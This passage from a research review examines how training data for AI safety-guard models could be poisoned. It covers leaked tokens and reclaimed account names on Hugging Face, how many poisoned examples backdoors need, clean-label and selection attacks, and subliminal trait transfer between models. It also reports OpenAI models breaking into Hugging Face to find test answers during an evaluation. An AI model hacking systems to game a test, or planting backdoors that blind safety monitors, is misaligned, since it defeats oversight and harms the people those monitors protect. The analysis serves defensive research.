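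*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, advises anyone who trains on web-scale data to treat both attacks as viable threats. It repeats the $60 and 6.5% figures from Carlini and colleagues without adding new measurements.

### Why files are different

Trajectory corpora are mostly text and usually small enough to publish whole. Users download the trajectories themselves, so an attacker couldn't alter them by buying an expired domain. A similar risk arises earlier, when a team collects tool descriptions from websites, because a tool's publisher could change its description after a reviewer has read it but before the team saves it. But outsiders can't easily predict when a team will collect the descriptions, and later changes don't affect the team's saved copy.

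Most open training data is on Hugging Face, in repositories, which are folders of files that their owners can update at any time. Each repository also keeps a record of earlier versions. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey), which describes a search by the company Truffle Security, counted about 815,000 dataset repositories on the site. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) points out that code requesting a model from the site by name alone gets the latest version. The same is true of datasets.

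For example, a team might read a sample of a trajectory corpus in March and approve it. In April, someone uploads a new version through the owner's account. Unless a training script that runs in May specifies the March version, it will use the new one, which nobody on the team has read.

Write access to the repository is harder to get than an expired domain, but it gives the attacker far more control. In a corpus of 20,000 trajectories, 0.01% would be two, but someone with write access could change any number of them, along with their labels. The change would be easier to discover, because the repository normally keeps the old version, although someone with enough access can rewrite the repository's history.

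### Who can write to a repository

The simplest way to change someone else's dataset is to obtain their access token, a code that lets a program act on behalf of an account. Ayrey searched public datasets and found 787 working Hugging Face tokens. Of these, 237 could write to repositories and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. An administrator of several organisations that publish training data had exposed one of the write tokens in one of those organisations' datasets.

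Truffle Security confirmed that the tokens worked, so outsiders could have used them, but it did not check whether anyone had. Hugging Face automatically cancels its own tokens when organisations on its Enterprise plan leak them in a public repository, but other leaked tokens may keep working. SecurityWeek reported that in 2023 researchers at the security company Lasso found 1,681 valid tokens on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission. The two searches covered different places, so the lower number in the later one doesn't show that leaks have become less common. The risk to any particular trajectory corpus is probably small, because an attacker would need a leaked token that gave access to that corpus's repository.

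An attacker may not need a token if the dataset's original owner has left the platform. Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face user or organisation account. For example, if the owner of an invented account called SafeRuns deletes it, scripts that request its trajectory corpus fail. If a stranger then registers SafeRuns and uploads a dataset under the old title, the scripts work again but fetch the stranger's data.

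A replacement is harder to notice if SafeRuns first transfers the corpus to another organisation. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so scripts keep working even after the owner deletes the SafeRuns account. Once a stranger registers the name and uploads a replacement, the redirect stops, and the scripts download the replacement without ever having failed.

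Saraf and Balassiano showed that someone can replace a model by registering its deleted owner's name on Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services for running AI models, still offered models whose owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one abandoned name and uploaded a substitute model containing hidden code, which then ran on the service's machines. They also found thousands of open-source software projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim. Google has scanned daily for models whose owners have gone since the problem was reported, but Saraf and Balassiano said in September 2025 that the wider risk remained.

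Saraf and Balassiano reported testing this trick only on models, and they planted code rather than misleading examples. It would presumably have worked on datasets too, because datasets on Hugging Face also carry their owners' account names.

### The July 2026 intrusion

An intruder could also change a dataset without going through its owner by breaking into the host. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July of that year, which began when a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in dataset-processing software to run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then stole credentials, spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site).

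OpenAI (2026) said the intruder was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking abilities, looking for the test's answers.

The dataset that started this incident exploited weaknesses in the software that opened it. This was not data poisoning, because it would have happened even if nobody had trained a model on the dataset. Fixing these two weaknesses would not stop a poisoned trajectory corpus, which could consist entirely of ordinary text with no executable code.

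The incident shows that an intruder can get deep into the systems of the main host for open datasets. Hugging Face did not say whether the stolen credentials would have allowed the intruder to change public files. The lack of tampering is only weak reassurance, because OpenAI's models were looking for answers and had no apparent reason to alter data.

### Contributions from strangers

Some datasets accept text from strangers by design. WildChat, for example, is a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Someone once pasted a working access key for an online service into one of them, and Ayrey found the same key in 10,162 places across 1,131 public datasets. The key's owner presumably never meant to publish it, but a person can get text into public training data this way just by using a chatbot, without an account on the site that hosts the data.

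The comparison with poisoning has limits. A key counts as present if one string survives, whereas a poisoned example must survive filtering and end up with a label that helps the attacker. Many of the 1,131 datasets may also be near-copies of one another. For instance, two re-uploads of the same code collection share all 19,977 of their live keys.

This route gives attackers less opportunity to poison the trajectory corpora described earlier, because models write most of them. Strangers have more influence over chat-safety data such as GuardSet, since they wrote some of its jailbreak prompts. A corpus built from real users' agent sessions would be more exposed than either, because any user could contribute a trajectory by running the agent. Someone else would normally decide whether to label it safe, however.

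### Copies

Once a bad example is in a public dataset, correcting the original may not be enough. Of the live keys that Ayrey found, 44% appeared in more than one dataset and 19,380 appeared in ten or more. This usually happened because people had built new datasets from the same large collections of code and web pages. Deleting a key from the first dataset leaves the other copies in place, and the same would be true of a poisoned trajectory.

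Researchers copy agent-safety data too, as Hong and colleagues did with Safiron's training data and three benchmarks. If the makers of one of these datasets later fixed a fault, guards trained on an older copy would keep the fault until someone retrained them. Anyone who uploads a copy under another account can also change it. A user who knows only the dataset's title might not notice, especially if the number of examples and the file names stayed the same.

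Old copies can also help expose tampering. Carlini and colleagues could compare today's CC-3M images with the originals because they had the original files. For LAION-400M, they had only numerical summaries of the original images, so they could not check whether the files were identical.

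## Backdoor triggers and how few poisoned examples are needed

An outsider who gets a few trajectories into a public corpus gains nothing if a guard model must be trained on thousands of them to learn the backdoor. Studies of image classifiers, chat models and agents have found that a backdoor can need anywhere from five to many thousands of poisoned examples, depending on what the attacker wants the model to do and how the developer trains it.

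### A rule and its exception

Nobody has to change the training procedure to plant a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the loss on a mixture of clean and poisoned data as a weighted sum:

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss on the clean examples, and $L_{\text{poison}}$ is the average loss on the poisoned ones, measured against the attacker's labels. If reducing one loss increased the other, training with a small $\varepsilon$ would favor reducing the clean loss. A backdoor avoids this conflict because the clean examples don't contain the trigger. Training can therefore reduce both losses by teaching the guard to judge ordinary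 trajectories correctly but call anything with the trigger safe.

Poisoned trajectories can account for a large share of the training loss even when $\varepsilon$ is small. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 trajectories, ten of them poisoned, and the guard has learned the normal task but not the exception. The guard assigns the recorded label a probability of 0.95 on each of the 990 clean trajectories and 0.05 on each of the ten poisoned ones. The clean trajectories then contribute about 51 to the total loss and the poisoned ones about 30. Learning the exception would remove more than a third of the remaining loss, although it affects only 1% of the data.

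If the same ten poisoned trajectories were in a corpus of 100,000, they would account for only 0.6% of the loss. But the model would still train on all ten in every pass through the data, and each would push it towards the attacker's label. The clean trajectories might do little to reverse those pushes because they lack the trigger. This is a reason to expect the number of poisoned examples to matter more than their share.

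The argument is weaker for poison without a trigger. If someone labelled some changes of bank details as safe, every correctly labelled example of the same harm would counteract the poison, so the proportion of poisoned examples would matter. Halder and colleagues study general damage to a model rather than backdoors, so they measure it against the poisoning rate.

### Spare capacity

Early work on backdoors already suggested that a tiny share of poisoned data could be enough. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier research had mostly tried to make models worse overall, often by poisoning around 20% of the training set. In its own experiment, about 50 poisoned images were added to roughly 600,000 used to train a face recognition system, a poisoning rate of about 0.008%. The system then mistook people showing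 a certain visual pattern for a person of the attacker's choice more than 90% of the time. The simulated attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. A narrower attack, which worked only on inputs resembling one particular image, needed five poisoned examples.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, explained when this is possible. A simple spam filter might give every word a weight and add the weights up. If ordinary mail never contains a certain word, the filter can give that word any weight without changing its verdict on ordinary mail, and an attacker can use this freedom to add a rule about the word. Manoj and Blum measure this freedom by the memorization capacity, which is the largest number of separate groups of inputs, none of which occur in ordinary data, that a family of models could label in any way while still labelling ordinary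 data correctly.

If this capacity is zero, they proved, no backdoor of the kind they define can succeed. If it is at least one, an attacker can plant a backdoor with a number of poisoned examples $m$ on the order of

$$m = \Omega\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker will tolerate failure, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that the whole attack fails. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, the VC dimension, measures how complicated a pattern the family of models $\mathcal{H}$ can fit, and $\Omega$ means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. The formula does not include the number of clean examples, so the same $m$ is enough whether the developer has a thousand of them or a billion.

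The proof assumes that the model fits every training example perfectly and that some model in the family is right about every ordinary case. Safety labels don't satisfy the second assumption, because reviewers often disagree about them. The formula also gives no usable number for a guard. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the VC dimension of a current language model makes bounds of this type very loose. The condition about spare room still applies. A guard with billions of parameters and only two possible labels almost certainly has spare room, because ordinary trajectories contain only a small part of all possible text.

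### Two hundred and fifty documents

The largest test of whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio, so larger models also saw more clean data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount.

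This made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each one, the team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated the run with three random seeds, for 72 runs in total. The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. The team measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output. A rise of 50 made the text noticeably worse.

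The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, every model produced gibberish after the trigger, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

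Model size and dataset size mostly grew together in these runs, so their effects are hard to separate. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the greater dilution of the poisoned examples. The extra runs on half and double the data help a little, since they vary the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping the model the same.

Souly and colleagues also resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed into fewer batches, the groups of examples a model processes together before each adjustment. When every example in a batch was poisoned, the attack took about four batches, or some 4,000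 examples. The team suspects that the number of separate adjustments also matters. Whether or not that is right, the figure of 250 examples comes from testing one behaviour under one training recipe.

### The same test in fine-tuning

Guard models usually learn their task during fine-tuning, so the team's fine-tuning experiments are more relevant. These experiments also avoid the ambiguity about size, because the team kept the model the same while changing the amount of clean data.

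In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For every poisoned example, the dataset also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest was ordinary conversation. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. According to a curve the team fitted to the results, the hundredfold increase would raise that number by only about three, though they caution that many other curves would fit as well. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger and refused all those without it.

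The team repeated the German test on GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5–9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. When the team raised the learning rate sixteenfold on datasets of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20. Developers normally choose this setting to get good accuracy quickly, and most would have no reason to consider its effect on security.

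Clean data did help when it came after the poison rather than mixed in with it. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia, and a long run of clean fine-tuning reduced the one in Llama almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But those examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor could not have chosen them so well. A guard may also get no later training, since labelling trajectories is often the last thing its developers train it to do.

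### Harder behaviours need more

Experiments in 2026 also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters, but they found that many more were needed. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to take an extra, unrequested action when a trigger was present. They trained it 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as planted if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when almost half the data was poisoned, and success became common only from about 1,000.

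This is good evidence that a high poisoning rate cannot make up for too few poisoned examples. It is weaker evidence that the amount of clean data doesn't matter, because it varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with the same data counts but different random seeds had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were nearly identical, so a single run is weak evidence of whether a given number of poisoned examples is enough.

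Pallakonda and colleagues also found that an attacker can use too many poisoned examples. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. The other 20 often misbehaved without the trigger, which would make the backdoor much easier to notice.

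Pretraining experiments show an even larger gap. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor during pretraining and then turned the models into agents with a full course of clean training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model (4 billion parameters) took the planted action on only 1.4% of test requests, even though a request counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded. This was a single run, and a run with twenty times as many documents produced a slightly lower rate, so the exact figure is unreliable. With about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training text, the rate averaged 10.5%. A different type of trigger raised it to 92.7% with the same share of poisoned text.

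These experiments are hard to compare with the 250-document result because they changed the behaviour, the trigger and the later training together. Kaneko's theory offers one reason why the number of poisoned examples needed varies. If labelled examples are the attacker's only way of teaching the model when to misbehave, then planting a backdoor is the same problem as learning a rule from examples, and a more complicated rule needs more of them. In his tests on four language models, an attacker could plant a simple secret rule, but attack success stayed at chance level for a rule designed to be as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem. By this reasoning, a rule based on one fixed feature of a trajectory should need few poisoned examples, while one that depends on how several steps fit together should need more.

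The evidence on model size is mixed. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the more effective trigger worked on 13.1% of requests in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend for a different kind of poison, which made models prefer one answer to another. Instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. So it isn't safe to assume that a small guard is either more or less vulnerable than the models in these studies.

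### When clean data helps the attacker

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where extra clean data makes an attack stronger, although all the results described so far suggest that it does nothing or slightly weakens one. In the simplest case, they trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a trigger and the wrong label 7. When they put the trigger on other digits, which had never been poisoned, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

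Without the clean images, the classifier could not tell whether the label 7 went with the trigger or with those particular digits. The clean images showed the same digits without the trigger and with the right labels, which left the trigger as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model, in which the planted behaviour carries over to new kinds of input with strength

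$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%. But clean data cannot make up for too few poisoned examples. With only ten, the strength stays below 1% however much clean data is added.

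Experiments on language models showed the same pattern. In one, 600 poisoned examples produced the planted behaviour in at most 10% of responses, and adding 20,000 matched clean examples raised this to about 72% in one model and 77% in another. Another test with 100,000 clean examples needed around 500 poisoned ones. The same poisoning rate could work well in a large dataset and fail completely in a small one. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone may therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

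The clean images affected how far the backdoor spread. The trigger almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, which the attacker had poisoned directly, with or without the clean images. A guard could probably learn to miss one poisoned kind of harm without help from clean data, but such data might matter more for whether the same trigger also hides other harms. Risk-trajectory corpora would supply suitable clean data, because their trajectories share a format and some pipelines generate safe and unsafe versions of the same run.

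The number of poisoned examples isn't decisive for every kind of poisoning, either. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which a hidden preference, passed from one model to another through its training data, nearly disappeared once a quarter of the data came from an unbiased model.

### What this means for 1,000 trajectories

AgentDoG 1.5 trains on about 1,000 examples, AuraGen produced about 20,000, and the first AgentDoG over 100,000. The table shows some of the poisoned-example counts above as shares of datasets of these sizes.

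| Poisoned examples | Share of 1,000 | Share of 20,000 | Share of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 50–90 (German test, GPT-3.5-turbo) | 5–9% | 0.25–0.45% | 0.05–0.09% |
| 250 (gibberish test, pretraining) | 25% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| 750 (no success below this, extra-action test) | 75% | 3.75% | 0.75% |

For the corpus of 1,000, the count and the percentage imply very different things. If an attack always required 250 poisoned examples, the attacker would have to write a quarter of the dataset, and someone would probably notice. If 0.00016% were always enough, the attacker would need less than a hundredth of one trajectory, which is absurd. Ten poisoned trajectories sound like very few, though the same amount sounds substantial when given as 1%, and neither figure shows whether the attack would work.

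The poisoned percentage doesn't transfer to fine-tuning because it only measures how much clean text surrounded the 250 documents, which didn't determine whether the attack worked. The count doesn't transfer either, because it depends on the task and the training recipe. Developers pretrain a model on each document about once, but often make several passes over a small fine-tuning set. Ten poisoned trajectories would give the model 50 exposures over five passes, though repeated examples presumably have less effect than new ones.

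The planted behaviour differs too. A guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" already produces both words, so a backdoor only has to change which one it outputs. That may be easier than teaching a model to write gibberish or take a new action. But a guard that writes out its reasoning first, as AgentDoG 1.5 does, would have to learn a misleading explanation as well as a different verdict.

The German test suggests that tens of poisoned examples might be enough to plant a simple fault in a guard trained on 1,000 examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) similarly reports that about 25 poisoned examples were enough in a small safety classifier trained on 546 examples, while ten were not. So ten trajectories may well be too few for a simple fault, and 250 are probably more than necessary.

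The attacker also has to get these examples into the final training set. If 50 are needed and the pipeline keeps one candidate in ten, the attacker would have to supply about 500 candidates designed for the same purpose, giving a reviewer many more chances to see the pattern. In a corpus of 100,000 without this filtering, the same 50 would be one example in 2,000. For simple faults, a larger corpus may therefore be easier to poison unnoticed than a small, heavily filtered one.

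### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would vary the number of poisoned examples and the corpus size separately on one guard model. Researchers could build trajectory corpora of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, with 10, 30, 100 or 300 poisoned examples in each. Each combination would need several runs because results near the threshold depend so much on chance. Five random seeds per combination would make 60 runs, and another 15 on clean data would show how often the guard misses the same harms without poisoning. That is fewer than half the runs that Pallakonda and colleagues carried out, though training on the largest corpora would take more compute. The researchers would keep the guards in the laboratory and delete them afterwards.

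The design pairs corpora that have the same poisoning rate but different counts, such as 10 poisoned examples in 1,000 and 100 in 10,000. Similar attack success rates within these pairs would show that the percentage matters, while similar rates for 100 poisoned examples in all three corpora would show that the count does. The researchers should run the test once with a fixed number of passes through the data and once with a fixed number of training updates, because when the passes are fixed, a larger corpus gives the model more training. They should also compare guards that give only a verdict with guards that explain it, and include harms that the poisoned examples never mention. If 30 examples in the smallest corpus reliably plant a fault in the guard, poisoning 3% of the data is enough. If even 300 fail, an outsider would have to write more than 30% of the corpus, and the sufficiency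 premise would not hold for small guard datasets.

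## Poisoned examples that look correct, and generators that produce them

Even if a few dozen examples can plant a simple fault in a guard model, the attacker still has to get them past the people and programs that check the data. Most of these checks test whether the label fits the trajectory. They would reject a run labelled safe in which the agent changes a supplier's bank details without permission. Whether an attacker can hide the poison therefore depends largely on whether it can work when every label is correct.

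### What counts as a clean label

Clean-label poisoning is poisoning in which every altered or added example still carries a label that a reviewer would accept. Researchers have usually treated this as a yes-or-no property. Fendley and colleagues propose measuring it instead, by checking whether a human would give each example the same label. For $m$ poisoned examples, one way to write this is

$$\text{clean-label share} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

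Here $y_i$ is the recorded label of example $x_i$ and $h(x_i)$ is the label a reviewer would choose. Each term is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Strict clean-label poisoning scores 1, and flipping the labels of clear-cut cases scores close to 0.

The score depends on who reviews the examples. AURA-Eval's reviewers disagreed about some agent actions, and a single reviewer would have had a fair chance of accepting a wrong label on one of them. An attacker who keeps to borderline cases can therefore use false labels that look correct. Image researchers seldom had this problem, because people rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a dog.

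Someone who carefully rereads the examples can tell mislabelled data from clean-label poison, because the poison's labels are reasonable. The labels in WildGuardMix were also reasonable, so accidental bias of the kind found there may differ from clean-label poison only in intent.

### Altered images and hidden phrases

The idea comes from image recognition. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a classifier to misjudge one particular photograph and otherwise behave normally. They altered training images so slightly that the labels still looked right, but the network's internal representation of those images resembled that of the target photograph. Training on them caused the network to put the target in the wrong category. About 50 altered images made the attack reliable when the victim retrained the whole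 network. The team pointed out that the attacker doesn't need to control the labels and could leave the images on the web for data collectors to find.

According to *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024), attacks of this kind make small changes, keep the labels the same, use no trigger, and do not reduce the trained model's performance. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) combined correct labels with a trigger. They made the images harder for the classifier to recognise, so it relied on the trigger instead.

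Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2021) applied concealed poisoning to text in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. They added 50 examples to the training data of a model that classifies text as positive or negative, and the model then often classified texts naming a certain film character as positive. None of the 50 examples contained the name, so searching the training data for it would not have found them. The team also described three defences that weakened the attack, but each reduced accuracy or required more human labour.

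Later work on images suggests that clean-label attacks can work but are unreliable. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) reports attacks that succeeded more than half the time with 1% of the training set poisoned, even though the attackers could not see the classifier's design or outputs. The defence in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) detected 99% of the poisoned images that two early methods produced, without making the classifier worse. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first success against networks trained from random starting weights, which implies that earlier attacks worked only when the victim was adapting an existing network. Guard developers adapt existing networks, so that limit would not have protected them.

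The image methods would be hard to apply directly to trajectories. People don't notice a slight change in a pixel's shade, but they can see every changed word, so attacks on text are often limited to substituting synonyms. An attack on one exact input is also of little use against an agent monitor, because a harmful run will rarely match the attacker's expected text word for word.

### Right labels, lopsided selection

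An attacker may not need to alter any examples. Suppose a corpus contains 200 trajectories in which an agent handles payments, and half of them are unsafe. Forty of the 200 use the same accounting program, and all forty are safe. Reviewers read every trajectory and find every label correct. A guard trained on this corpus could still learn that payments through that program are safe, and later miss a theft carried out through it.

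If each of the forty runs had been as likely to be unsafe as safe, the odds of all forty being safe would be about one in a trillion, so chance does not explain the pattern. Several ordinary events could have caused it. The program's maker might have contributed its own demonstration runs, which naturally went well. The generator might have used a template for that program that never included a risk. A format checker might have rejected the unsafe runs because of how the program reports errors. Or someone might have contributed the safe runs and held back the unsafe ones.

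The corpus would contain the same forty trajectories in all four cases. Each one is an accurate record of a safe run, and deleting any one of them would not remove the pattern. The file doesn't contain the evidence of intent, which is the runs that somebody left out and the reason for leaving them out.

Searching for such patterns also produces many false positives. If a tool appears in only five trajectories, all five will be safe by chance one time in 32. In a corpus with 1,000 tools or phrases that each appear in five trajectories, about 31 would appear only in safe ones, even if nobody had tampered with the data.

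Choosing which existing examples to train on can be enough to change a model. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that selects pairs of answers from an existing collection without writing any new data. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, used it on a small OLMo model with public collections such as Stack Exchange. After training on the selected pairs, the model often showed a preference for owls. This preference barely appeared when the training settings let the model drift further from its starting point. The same model selected the pairs and learned from them, which may have made the task easier.

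AgentDoG 1.5 also uses an automatic score to select its final 1,000 examples, with the benign aim of training a better guard. Someone who could influence such a score could change what the guard learns without changing any labels.

### Traits that pass between models

When a model (the teacher) writes data, it may leave unintended traces of its own behaviour in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a teacher to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model (the student) on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Harmful behaviour also passed through numbers. Researchers call this effect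 subliminal learning.

Part of the explanation is that teacher and student began as the same model. A simplified version of the argument supposes that both start with weights $\theta_0$, and that a small change $\delta$ gave the teacher its trait. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's output on some input responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The movement in the teacher's direction is

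$$\delta^\top\big(\eta\, J^\top J\,\delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the trait in that step, even if the input is unrelated to the trait. If the student had started from other weights, one of the two $J$s would belong to a different model and the result could be negative. The argument covers only a single small step, so it does not prove that a whole training run will transfer the trait.

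Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared start matters by varying what small teacher and student models had in common. They counted a run as a success if the student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% succeeded, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, two separate model families, 14% succeeded, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Transfer can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is much weaker.

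*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a compatible explanation. An instruction such as "love owls" acts much like pushing the model's internal activity in one fixed direction. Part of that direction is specific to the model, so it helps predict the same model's text on unrelated subjects but predicts another model's text less reliably.

The effect also depends on the training method. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues showed that this depended on the amount of data. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student model named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after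 full training and 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA add-on. With 500,000 sequences, full training also transferred the preference strongly. These figures come from whichever learning rate produced the strongest preference, so a developer who tuned for accuracy might see a weaker effect.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait usually faded if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched, but in only 12.9% or 19.9% when they differed. The untrained model did so in 8.9%. This would do little to protect a guard, which normally reads trajectories through the same template in training and in use.

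*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that capabilities and backdoors, as well as preferences, can pass from teacher models to students this way. In one experiment, a student trained on answers to general instructions from a teacher that was better at counting letters. The student's own accuracy at counting letters rose by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student from another model family gained nothing from similar data, although it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

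Ordinary sentences, like numbers, can pass a trait from a teacher model to a student. Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes, and used a second model to reject any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A student trained on paraphrases from a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the gain was still 18.1 points. The effect was strong for two of the five animals in the main test, weak for two, and not statistically significant for the fifth. The teacher and student were the same model throughout.

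### Phantom Transfer

The need for a shared base model would limit the danger, because a guard often starts from a different model than the one that wrote its data. In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026, since revised), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found a related effect that crosses model families more easily. A teacher model with a hidden preference for one arbitrary topic (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) wrote short answers to prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions. Filters then removed the answers that visibly referred to the topic.

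The team then trained other models on the remaining answers and asked each one about 50 "name your favourite" questions. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the chosen topic. The table shows how often two students named the topic after learning from a Gemma-3 teacher. In the control, the team deleted only a random tenth of the data. The "informed judge" was a model given the topic and the attack method, and it deleted whatever looked suspicious.

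| Topic | GPT-4.1: control | GPT-4.1: informed judge | GPT-4.1: paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini: control | GPT-4.1 mini: informed judge | GPT-4.1 mini: paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

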